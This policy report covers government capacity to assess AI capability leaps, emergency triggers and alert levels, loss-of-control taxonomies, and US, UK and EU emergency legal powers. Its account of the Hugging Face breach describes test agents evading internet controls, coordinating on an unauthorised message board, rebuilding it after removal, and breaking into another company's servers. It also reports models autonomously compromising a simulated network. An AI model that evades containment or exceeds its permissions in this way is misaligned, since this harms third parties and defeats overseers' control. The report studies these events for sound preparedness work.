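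## Who could assess a leap, and how fast could experts be added?

In the first days after a reported leap, officials need to know whether the new skill is real and how much it adds to the tools attackers already have. They also need to know who can use it, how soon other models will match it, and whether existing defences still work. The Fable 5 dispute was largely about how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

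Testers who have the model can check the skill and compare it with older models within days. The developer knows who has access and how well the safeguards hold. Judging whether a hospital or bank could withstand an attack requires people who defend such networks for a living. Few governments have all this expertise in one place.

### A worked example: the Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of two OpenAI models on its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help.

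The institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, was a weakly defended network with a planted route for models to find. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has stronger defences and no planted route. UK AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their underlying skill.

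| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The 23 successful runs would have cost about $6,700 in total if each had cost the median. IFP, a science and technology policy think tank, estimates that a technical expert costs the US government about $350,000 a year in total, or roughly $6,700 a week. The test was cheap to run, but building it took five months of skilled work. A government that started building such a range after a leap might not finish before open-weight models caught up four to seven months later.

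Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The models still had no login details. The next version will test break-ins from outside separately from attacks that begin inside the network.

The table below sets the results against what a minister would need to know.

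| Question | What the test showed |
|---|---|
| Is the skill real? | Yes, in a simulation, with the head start described above |
| How much does it add? | A lot compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the institute cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than its older ranges |
| Who can use it? | Unknown, because the safeguards were off; OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter ones |
| How soon will others match it? | Unknown, because the institute had tried only OpenAI's models on this network |
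| Do defences work? | Automated controls did not stop the models, but no security team was watching for them |

A jump from no successes to all successes on a test can make an improvement look more abrupt than it was. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found a smaller rise on tasks involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard tasks, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category. A minister should therefore ask for results from more than one kind of test.

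Other developers may catch up quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a second company's model reached about the same level as Mythos Preview, which had become public the same month. When a model fails a test, that is weak evidence that it is safe. UK AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. It had warned in July that lower-budget tests can understate the risk, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

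The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November. So a prepared team with access to the model and a finished test can answer part of a minister's question in four days, before the model is released. The public didn't get that answer for another two and a half weeks.

### Who could do the work

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Access to unreleased models |
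|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Less than a third of UK AISI's | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | Voluntary agreements |
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff | £60 million | Voluntary agreements |
| NSA | Classified | Classified | Voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 |
| US national laboratories | Thousands of scientists, most of them on other work | Mostly for other work | Through other agencies and developers |
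| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff | Part of the European Commission's budget | Legal power to demand access since August 2026 |

CAISI has well-regarded experts but little money. By late October 2026 the Commerce Department had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A loan from a federal technology fund adds about $5 million a year for two years. IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan.

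In a request that predates Mythos Preview, the administration asked Congress for $16 million more for CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the money would pay for 34 more posts, including two for senior specialists in offensive hacking, and allow the centre to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four. NIST expected to fill the posts gradually, so they would provide the equivalent of only 25 full-time staff in the first year.

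CAISI has lacked stable leadership as well as money. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next head resigned within months, and NIST's director has been filling in. Days before the shutdown, CAISI tested Fable 5, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House in response. Hospitals, smaller companies and most allies cannot read the unpublished findings, though officials still can.

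UK AISI is in a stronger position. Its parent department, DSIT, says it has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several flaws found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. But the institute's budget fell from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million a year, and DSIT plans to keep it there until 2030. If good tests keep getting more expensive, that money will pay for fewer of them.

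The American work is also split between classified and unclassified testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, while the NSA runs the classified tests of hacking ability. The Energy Department's national laboratories have weapons scientists with security clearances who can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build a bomb. A full assessment may need all three, and someone with the clearances to combine their findings.

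Unlike CAISI, the EU AI Office has legal powers but few testers of its own. In 2025 it sought about €9 million of outside technical help evaluating models. A panel of up to 60 independent experts can also formally alert it to a dangerous model.

### How many testers would it take?

The illustrative calculation below assumes four tests per model (hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control) and 50 staff-days per test, or five people working for two weeks. In a normal quarter, six new models arrive, and each tester spends 30 days on testing and the rest on building new tests and other work. In an emergency, officials want results in ten working days on three models: the new one, its closest rival and the best open-weight model.

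| | Normal quarter | Emergency, all four risks | Emergency, hacking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Tests per model | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Staff-days per test | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total staff-days | 1,200 | 600 | 150 |
| Days available per tester | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Testers needed | 40 | 60 | 15 |

UK AISI could probably find 60 people by taking staff off research. CAISI could not, but it might be able to run just the hacking tests if enough of its staff had the right skills. Testing for one risk instead of all four cuts the number of testers needed by three quarters, so officials should decide which risk worries them most before they look for more people. If they still need all four tests, a body with 40 testers has to find 20 more almost immediately.

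### Ways to add experts

The times below are rough estimates for the point at which a new expert could do useful work.

| Route | Likely time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Standing reserve | Days | Officials must recruit, vet and train it beforehand |
| Staff from another agency | One to four weeks | The home agency may need them in the same crisis |
| Secondment from a university or nonprofit | One to three months | Contracts and clearance |
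| Emergency hiring | Two to four months | Pay and clearance |
| US Tech Force | Months for recruits, weeks for current members | Most are early in their careers |
| Company staff on loan | Days to weeks | Conflicts of interest |
| Advisory panel | Days | It interprets tests but does not run them |

Security clearance is the hardest delay to shorten. A first top-secret clearance in the United States took about eight months on average in 2024 and 2025, longer than the response window for a hacking skill. Agencies can sometimes grant interim access sooner, and experts without clearance can help with CAISI's unclassified tests. But only people who already hold clearances can be sure of joining the NSA's work in time.

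A reserve avoids the delay by vetting people before a crisis. In 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, including leaders at Meta and OpenAI, part-time officers. A reserve for AI testing would need hands-on engineers who train on the government's own systems every few months. In March, CAISI invited outside experts to express interest in working with it (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). It could start a reserve by clearing the best of them.

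Secondments are easier to arrange, because US law already lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits for up to two years at a time. The same law does not cover ordinary companies. IFP considers such loans, together with staff lent by other agencies, too piecemeal to support even a small version of CAISI, but a two-week emergency would require less.

Emergency hiring lets an agency skip some of the usual competition for a post, but a new employee still needs background checks and has to leave another job. Pay is also a problem, since most of the technical posts in NIST's request carry salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000, far below those at leading AI companies. NIST has special authority to hire critical technical experts, and a bill would extend it to 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

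The federal personnel office announced the US Tech Force in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists in government for two-year terms. The first recruits were due by the end of March 2026, so even on schedule, recruitment would take more than three months. The programme is more useful as a pool of staff whom agencies can reassign in a crisis than as a way to recruit during one.

### Who can advise without a stake in the answer?

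Company engineers are the quickest source of skill because they know how to get the best performance from a model. Anthropic agreed to assign staff to government testers as part of the Fable 5 settlement. But an Anthropic engineer has a reason to understate a danger in Claude and overstate one in an OpenAI model, and would also see OpenAI's secrets while testing its model. US criminal law generally bars federal employees, including temporary ones, from work that directly affects their own finances or those of an outside employer, unless they get a waiver. Many AI researchers also own shares in their companies.

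Company staff would normally avoid conflicts of interest by standing aside from cases that involve their employer or its rivals. With only a handful of frontier developers, that would rule them out of nearly every case. A more workable rule would let them help set up tests of their own employer's model, while government employees choose the tests, check the results and write the advice. The government could then use the company's knowledge without relying on its judgment.

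Outside contractors can have conflicts too. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described a test of chemistry risks that the data company Scale had published with the centre. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought almost half of Scale in 2025. The test may still be a good one, but government chemists should check it before anyone uses it to judge models from Meta or its competitors.

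Excluding everyone with industry experience would be worse. The UK AI Security Institute says its chief technology officer once led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. People who have left a company and sold their shares are much less of a problem than those who plan to return. Burns's removal, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, may discourage others from making the same move.

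Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is one model for turning test results into advice. The government's chief scientific adviser usually chairs it and chooses members to suit each emergency. The group gives ministers a single account of what the evidence supports and how uncertain it is. It can meet within days, and it first met on Covid-19 on 22 January 2020, before Britain had confirmed a case. Its later advice on Covid-19 drew serious criticism.

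An AI version could bring together testers, hospital security staff and experts on open-weight models to cover the questions that Zero Energy left open. It would be harder to staff than a pandemic panel, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them, while many epidemiologists work at universities. Publishing members' interests and the panel's disagreements would help ministers judge the advice.

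### Could AI tools do the assessing?

AI already does some of the work of assessing models. CAISI uses automated tests of programming, reasoning and mathematics, according to NIST (2026). The models in the Zero Energy test ran for hours without a human operator. AI could also read the test records. IFP notes that testers may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it failed because it lacked the skill or because the question was flawed.

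Designing the tests is harder to automate, as METR found when it had models try. An automated system can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices, so an error like the one in Zero Energy would affect every result. The best AI assessor might come from the company under test or from a rival. Testers could reduce that risk by using models from several developers and checking a sample of the judgments by hand.

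If AI tools halved the staff-days per test, the number of testers needed for the full emergency assessment calculated above would fall from 60 to 30, slightly fewer than the 34 posts NIST has requested for CAISI.

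## What should count as an AI emergency?

In November 2026, UK AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over the institute's hardest test network in every run. That finding doesn't settle whether there was an emergency, since the network was a simulation and nobody was harmed. For planning purposes, an emergency is a situation that justifies measures a government would not ordinarily take, such as making a company withdraw a product. When the United States restricted Fable 5, it had not published a test for when such measures are justified, and officials gave different accounts of what would end the restriction.

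### Three kinds of trigger

A government can respond to a measured capability, to harm that has already occurred, or to signs that harm is near.

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | A model takes over a well-defended test network | A jump before anyone is hurt | Skills that nobody tested, and models that outsiders cannot test |
| Harm that has occurred | Attackers use a model to shut down a hospital | Real events, whatever skill lay behind them | Slow or hidden harm, and the chance to prevent it |
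| Signs that harm is near | A thief copies a model's weights, or a model breaks out of a test | Dangers that the tests did not foresee | Signs that staff see but do not recognise |

Many developers already use capability triggers in their safety policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. Developers who follow the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI must define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when they will reach it. Officials who have that estimate can prepare before a test shows that a model has reached that level.

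Harm is easier to explain to the public than a test score, but it comes late. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a developer may also never see it. For example, a company might notice that its model has helped someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next.

Harm triggers also miss damage that builds up slowly. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but no single conversation would count as an incident. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking the rate of such cases and acting when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

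They also name three events that should always raise the alarm, even if nobody has been hurt: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of one. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's list of diseases that countries must always report. It makes sense where there is little time to intervene, severe and permanent harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

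Gomez and colleagues applied all eight of their criteria to ten incidents. Five of the incidents called for an international response and two for a lower-level alert. The other three, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, did not qualify because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Requiring confirmation is a weakness in an emergency, when investigators may need weeks to establish what role a model played.

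### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control is the hardest of the three alarm events to define. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lost control of an AI system. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost.

They placed these 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop, which includes both preventing the AI system from doing more harm and interrupting the damage it has already set off. Both axes run from 0 to 100 and use economic cost as a stand-in, with $1 at the bottom and $550 trillion at the top:

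score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Each tenfold rise in cost therefore adds about 6.8 points. The authors divide the scale into three categories.

| Category | What it covers | Boundary | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion (a score of 62) | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | From $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
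| Strict loss of control | The worst and most permanent outcomes, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if losses reached $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation. But the assessment set the threshold at $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. A $500 million power failure caused by an AI system would therefore count only as a deviation, even though the assessment would have treated the same failure as a national-level event if a hacker had caused it.

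Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate for both axes, so every scenario falls on a diagonal line. A model that copied itself onto thousands of computers and then did nothing would be very persistent but cost little, so it has no obvious place on the chart. They leave such cases to future research, along with the question of which deviations warn of something worse.

Their playbook avoids capability thresholds, because researchers disagree about which skills could lead to loss of control, what those skills consist of and how much of each would be dangerous. It looks instead at what people let an AI system do:

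- **Deployment context:** decide whether the setting is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure, the military and AI research are, and work out how a failure could spread to other systems.
- **Affordances:** give the system only the tools and connections its task needs, after considering everything it could do with each one.
- **Permissions:** authorise only the actions the task requires, and weigh what people lose when they supervise less.

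The authors add that a future system might persuade people to grant it more tools and permissions. They expect competition to erode these limits anyway, until some systems have enough skill and access to cause a disaster if they malfunction or pursue goals their makers did not intend. They argue that nobody could guarantee safety at that point, and that governments would need constant monitoring and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

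This is useful advice, but most of it applies before anything goes wrong. It does not cover who should do what on the day an emergency starts. The longer-term argument includes no dates or probabilities, so a government could not use it as a trigger.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test case for these categories. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products and worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Some got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test.

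The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What people understood |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The team did not set off a wider response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | Staff traced it to agents using the message board, but decided the test could continue |
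| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing | The leaders of the repair did not grasp that agents had been working together |
| 9–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI apparently did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | It did not know who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach |
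| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public learned the source |

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently learned its agents had attacked another company only because Hugging Face went public about the attack. The facts still came out slowly. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a detailed report, while OpenAI had published seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

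Axios reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any software it sent to users, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026).

No public evidence suggests losses anywhere near $1.4 billion, so under the taxonomy this was a deviation, though an unusually persistent one. OpenAI's repair in early July wiped out the agents' message board, but the agents had built another by 8 July. OpenAI did not understand the activity until late July, after which it was easy to stop.

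The criteria that Gomez and colleagues proposed would probably lead to a different answer, because a developer had lost control of its agents, which is one of their three automatic alarms. The answers differ because the taxonomy sorts events by their eventual cost, which nobody knows on the first day. The taxonomy can help a government decide how serious an incident was, but a government that waited for $1.4 billion in losses would have ignored every warning in the table.

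Some people object to calling this loss of control. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that talk of AI "going rogue" shifts blame from a badly run experiment to the model. OpenAI's findings partly support this. Its agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in a later test that used the instructions and software set-up of its public product. But a government still has to respond if agents in a badly run experiment break into other companies' systems.

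### What a positive test is worth

Suppose officials test 1,000 models over several years, and 20 of them (2 per cent) have made a dangerous jump. The test catches 90 per cent of these jumps, so it flags 18 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 980, which adds 98. Only 18 of the 116 flagged models have made a dangerous jump, so a model that tests positive has about a 15.5 per cent chance of having made one.

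These numbers are an illustration, but the pattern is general. When dangerous jumps are rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms.

Whether to act also depends on what the measure costs and how much good it would do. Acting pays when:

chance of a true jump > cost of acting ÷ (loss × share of the loss averted)

Suppose a true jump would cause a loss of 100 units and acting would avert half of it. A measure that costs 2 units, such as warning hospitals, is worth taking if the chance of a true jump is above 4 per cent (2 ÷ 50). One that costs 20, such as withdrawing a popular model, is worth taking only if the chance is above 40 per cent. After one positive test, officials should therefore warn hospitals but leave the model on sale.

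A second test can change the decision. The table assumes that it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

| Evidence | Chance of a true jump | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 2% | 1 |
| One positive result | 15.5% | 7.8 |
| Two positive results | 62% | 31 |
| One positive, one negative | 2% | 1 |

Two positive results would justify withdrawing the model. If the second result is negative, the chance returns to its original level, and even the warning is no longer worth issuing.

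It matters a great deal that the tests are independent, because a second result would add little if both teams used the same flawed simulation. Speed matters too. If a second test took so long that withdrawing the model would avert only a quarter of the loss, withdrawal would be worthwhile only if the probability of danger were above 80 per cent, and two positive results would not be enough.

People can also disagree about the other inputs. If one model in ten made a dangerous jump, a single positive result would mean a 50 per cent chance that the model had made one, which would justify withdrawal at once. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 100, withdrawal would be justified at any chance above 4 per cent. Two people may therefore accept the same test result but disagree about withdrawal, because one fears a catastrophe and the other expects a bad month of hacking.

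### Graded levels

A government that recognizes only normal conditions and emergencies must either ignore most warnings or overreact to many of them. With several alert levels, it can take modest steps on weak evidence and save drastic ones for when it knows more. Zhang and colleagues report that China's 2025 guidelines for generative AI services define four levels of incident severity. The United States has a similar scale for cyber incidents.

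*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of response to an AI system that is already out of control. Class 0 responses affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 can include shutting down groups of data centres or cutting network connections. Class 2 means turning off power and other critical infrastructure, which could harm billions of people and would make sense only to prevent something worse.

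A capability jump needs smaller steps than these, because it may not have hurt anyone. The levels below are one way to apply the calculation.

| Level | Evidence | Measures | Who declares it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | One positive test or credible warning sign | Repeat the test, warn key defenders privately, call in extra testers | Head of the testing body | After 14 days, or sooner if the repeat is negative |
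| Alert | Two independent positive results | Brief hospitals, banks and utilities; ask the developer to limit access | A minister | After 30 days unless renewed |
| Emergency | Harm under way, or strong evidence that it is close | Order a withdrawal, disconnect exposed systems | Head of government | After 7 days unless renewed |

Under this scheme, the alert of 27 June would have justified a watch if officials had heard about it. A watch would have required very little. OpenAI's staff already knew about the message board, but a second team might have grasped how serious it was before the agents reached Hugging Face.

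Using levels can also produce many false alarms. In the example there are more than five for every true one, and hospital staff who receive repeated needless warnings may ignore a real one. This is a reason to keep the lowest level private and involve only people who can check the evidence.

### Who declares an emergency, and when does it end?

Testers are well placed to start a watch, since they understand the evidence and the measures require few resources. They should not decide whether to withdraw a product that millions of people use, because they have no mandate to weigh the economic and political consequences. Gruetzemacher's scheme likewise requires approval from a higher level of government for each more severe step.

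Some steps may have to happen before senior officials can meet. Gruetzemacher distinguishes deliberate escalation, which suits an AI system that is resisting people, from automatic circuit-breakers, which suit accidents that spread too fast for people to follow. The Hugging Face breach had features of both kinds of emergency. The agents began to cooperate without anyone planning it, as in an accident, but they also found new routes when OpenAI closed old ones, as a system resisting people might.

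On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI has since changed the default, and now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A government could use the same rule for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, but using it for a nationwide shutdown would be risky because most alarms may be false.

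Declaring an international emergency is harder still, because no single official is in charge. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by a humanitarian worker, treats who decides as a more fundamental question than the technical ones. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests drafting agreements in advance and leaving the hardest questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until states are ready to approve the agreements.

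Gruetzemacher recommends keeping each measure against a hostile AI system in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting the measures sooner returns everyone to the starting point. OpenAI's early-July repair shows the danger. It removed the message board but not the agents' ability to make another, and testing resumed.

That rule does not work well for a capability jump, because the new skill never goes away. A government that waited for the threat to vanish would keep its special powers forever. It could instead lift a restriction when the most exposed organisations have fixed their software, or when open-weight models can do the same thing and restricting one company's model no longer gives defenders more time.

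An expiry date is a useful backstop if officials forget or ignore these conditions. But renewal can become routine, so each renewal should require a new test and a fresh statement of the evidence. The evidence can change quickly. Dubach notes that Hugging Face was still correcting its account of a third party's role on 30 July, two weeks after its first announcement.

### Fixed thresholds or discretion?

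With fixed thresholds, companies know what to expect, and a government has a harder time punishing one it dislikes. Officials can also act quickly, because the debate over where to set the thresholds has already happened.

A company that knows the threshold for an emergency can aim just below it, for example by testing its model with a small token budget. A secret threshold, like the one in Executive Order 14409, is harder to game, but outsiders cannot tell whether the government applies it fairly. Thresholds also become outdated. A rule to declare an emergency whenever a model completed UK AISI's The Last Ones network would have been useful in April 2026, but would have given ministers almost no information by December, when models were taking over a much harder network.

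Developers do not agree on what to measure. Stix and colleagues found that one Anthropic threshold for AI research was whether a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was whether AI had substantially sped up progress, so a model could meet one threshold without meeting the other.

Discretion lets officials respond to surprises better than a fixed list would. A list drawn up in 2025 would probably not have mentioned agents that leave each other notes in a software library. But officials may use a vague power against a company for political reasons, as some people suspected in the Fable 5 case, or fail to use it because acting is awkward. The question of what counts as an emergency will become more pressing if California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gets the power he proposed in November to shut down AI agents in an emergency (Newsweek, *Gavin Newsom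 wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI*, 2026).

A sensible compromise is to set thresholds at which officials must make a decision, but leave the decision to them. Crossing a threshold would automatically start low-cost measures and give a named official perhaps 48 hours to raise the alert level or record why not. The official could also act below the threshold, but would have to explain why to a court or legislative committee soon afterwards. This would make overreaction and inaction easier to spot, though it would not prevent bad decisions.

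The thresholds would need revising at least every few months at the 2026 pace of AI progress. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) recommends using records of real incidents to refine them. The three missed warnings at OpenAI would be a good place to start, since they show what an approaching breach looked like to the people who saw it first.

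## Which legal powers could be used within days?

Declaring a leap in AI an emergency gives officials no new authority by itself. They still need a law that covers the model, its developer and the step they want to take. In December 2026 the US president could cut off a foreign AI company within a day, but no US law clearly allowed the government to make an American company shut down a dangerous model within the United States. The European Union had such a power, though it was slower to use. Britain's emergency powers were broad enough to cover almost anything inside the country, but ministers had never used them for AI.

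| Law | Who may act | What they must find | How long it lasts | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US, 1977) | President | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | One year, renewable | Courts; Congress, subject to a veto |
| Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | President, usually through agencies | National defence requires the order | No fixed limit, but Congress must keep renewing the Act | Courts |
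| Communications Act, section 706 (US, 1934) | President | A national emergency for radio; war or a threat of war for wires | For wires, up to six months after the war or threat ends | Courts; a duty to pay owners compensation |
| Stafford Act (US, 1988) | President, usually at a governor's request | States need federal help | Varies by declaration | Congress controls the money |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK, 2004) | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would take too long | A threat of serious damage and an urgent need for new rules | 30 days at most | Parliament and courts |
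| AI Act, Article 93 (EU, 2024) | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed limit | EU courts |

### What an American president could do

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the fastest of the American laws. The president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, name the powers to be used and sign an order on the same day. The order can ban dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Such an order could stop American companies from paying a Chinese AI developer or renting computers to it.

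IEEPA is poorly suited to American developers because it is a law about foreign dealings. The government could argue that the threat comes from foreign hackers who use an American model, and that foreign investors in OpenAI and Anthropic provide the foreign interest the law requires. Even then, an American company's service to American customers would be a strange target.

Congress also exempted "information or informational materials" from IEEPA, whatever their format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption to block orders against TikTok, one of them hours before a ban on new downloads was due to start. An AI developer would probably argue that a model's answers, or its published weights, are information too.

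The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. On 27 March 2020, President Trump used it to make General Motors prioritize contracts for ventilators. In an AI emergency, the government could use it to get computing power for testers or to have a security company protect hospitals first. The Act also lets agencies demand information, and the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 was based on that power.

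The Defense Production Act is designed to make companies supply goods and services, and it contains no clear power to make a company stop its work. The government can also use the Act to allocate scarce materials and services, so it might try to slow a training run by directing chips to other users. A court would probably ask whether the government was really allocating chips or using the power to shut down the run. The criminal penalties, a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, are small for a frontier developer. Most of the Act's powers are also temporary. Congress's 2018 renewal ran only to September 2025, so using them after that depends on further extensions.

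Section 706 of the Communications Act looks more powerful. It lets the president close or take over radio stations in a national emergency, and facilities for "wire communication" in a war or under a threat of war. Congress added wires in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. A president might claim that this power covers the cables serving a data centre. No court has decided whether Section 706 applies to the internet, and a jump in a model's capabilities is not by itself a threat of war. Closing the cables would also cut off every other customer in the building.

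The Stafford Act is more useful after an attack than before one. It pays for federal staff, supplies and aid to states, and Trump used it nationwide for Covid-19 on 13 March 2020. It could help a state whose hospitals had lost the use of their computers, but it doesn't authorize anyone to give orders to an AI company.

### How far courts would let these laws stretch

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports. Six of the nine justices rejected that reading, and three of the six added that Congress must speak clearly before a president can claim a power of such economic importance.

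The ruling left the president's power to block foreign transactions largely intact. A ban on dealing with a foreign developer would therefore be fairly secure legally, but a president who used IEEPA to create safety standards or a licensing system for American models would face the same objection as the tariffs. Courts have also become less willing to trust agencies' readings of the law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency's reading just because a statute is ambiguous.

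A president cannot easily rely on constitutional powers alone either. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills because no law had authorised it.

An unlawful order can still achieve its purpose before a court rules. The first of the tariffs had been in force for about a year when the Supreme Court struck them down. Open-weight models would probably match a new hacking skill in that time. Courts can move much faster, as the TikTok cases showed, but judges may hesitate to suspend an order when officials say lives are at risk. So these rulings limit what a president can keep in place more than what a president can do in the first week.

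### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Ministers could use them to order a data centre to close, take over property with or without compensation, or require internet companies to block a service.

Three tests must be met:

- an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen;
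- the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or limit some part of it;
- the need is urgent, and existing laws would be too slow or might not work well enough.

An emergency here means an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in Britain, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. The Act lists what counts as damage to human welfare, including deaths, injuries, and disruption to health services, communications, transport and supplies of money, food, water or energy.

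A wave of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals would clearly qualify as an emergency under the Act. A test result showing that a model could carry out such attacks is a harder case. The Act covers threats as well as damage, so ministers could act before any hospital failed, but they would have to show that the emergency was "about to occur". That would be easier if the model's weights were already public than if they were still in a company's laboratory.

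The regulations must also be proportionate to the emergency. They cannot ban strikes, introduce conscription or change the Human Rights Act, and courts can overturn them. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they end after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

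During Covid-19, ministers relied on public-health law and a new Act passed in March 2020 rather than Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Britain has no comparable law for AI, so Part 2, which has never been used, might be the only option in an AI emergency.

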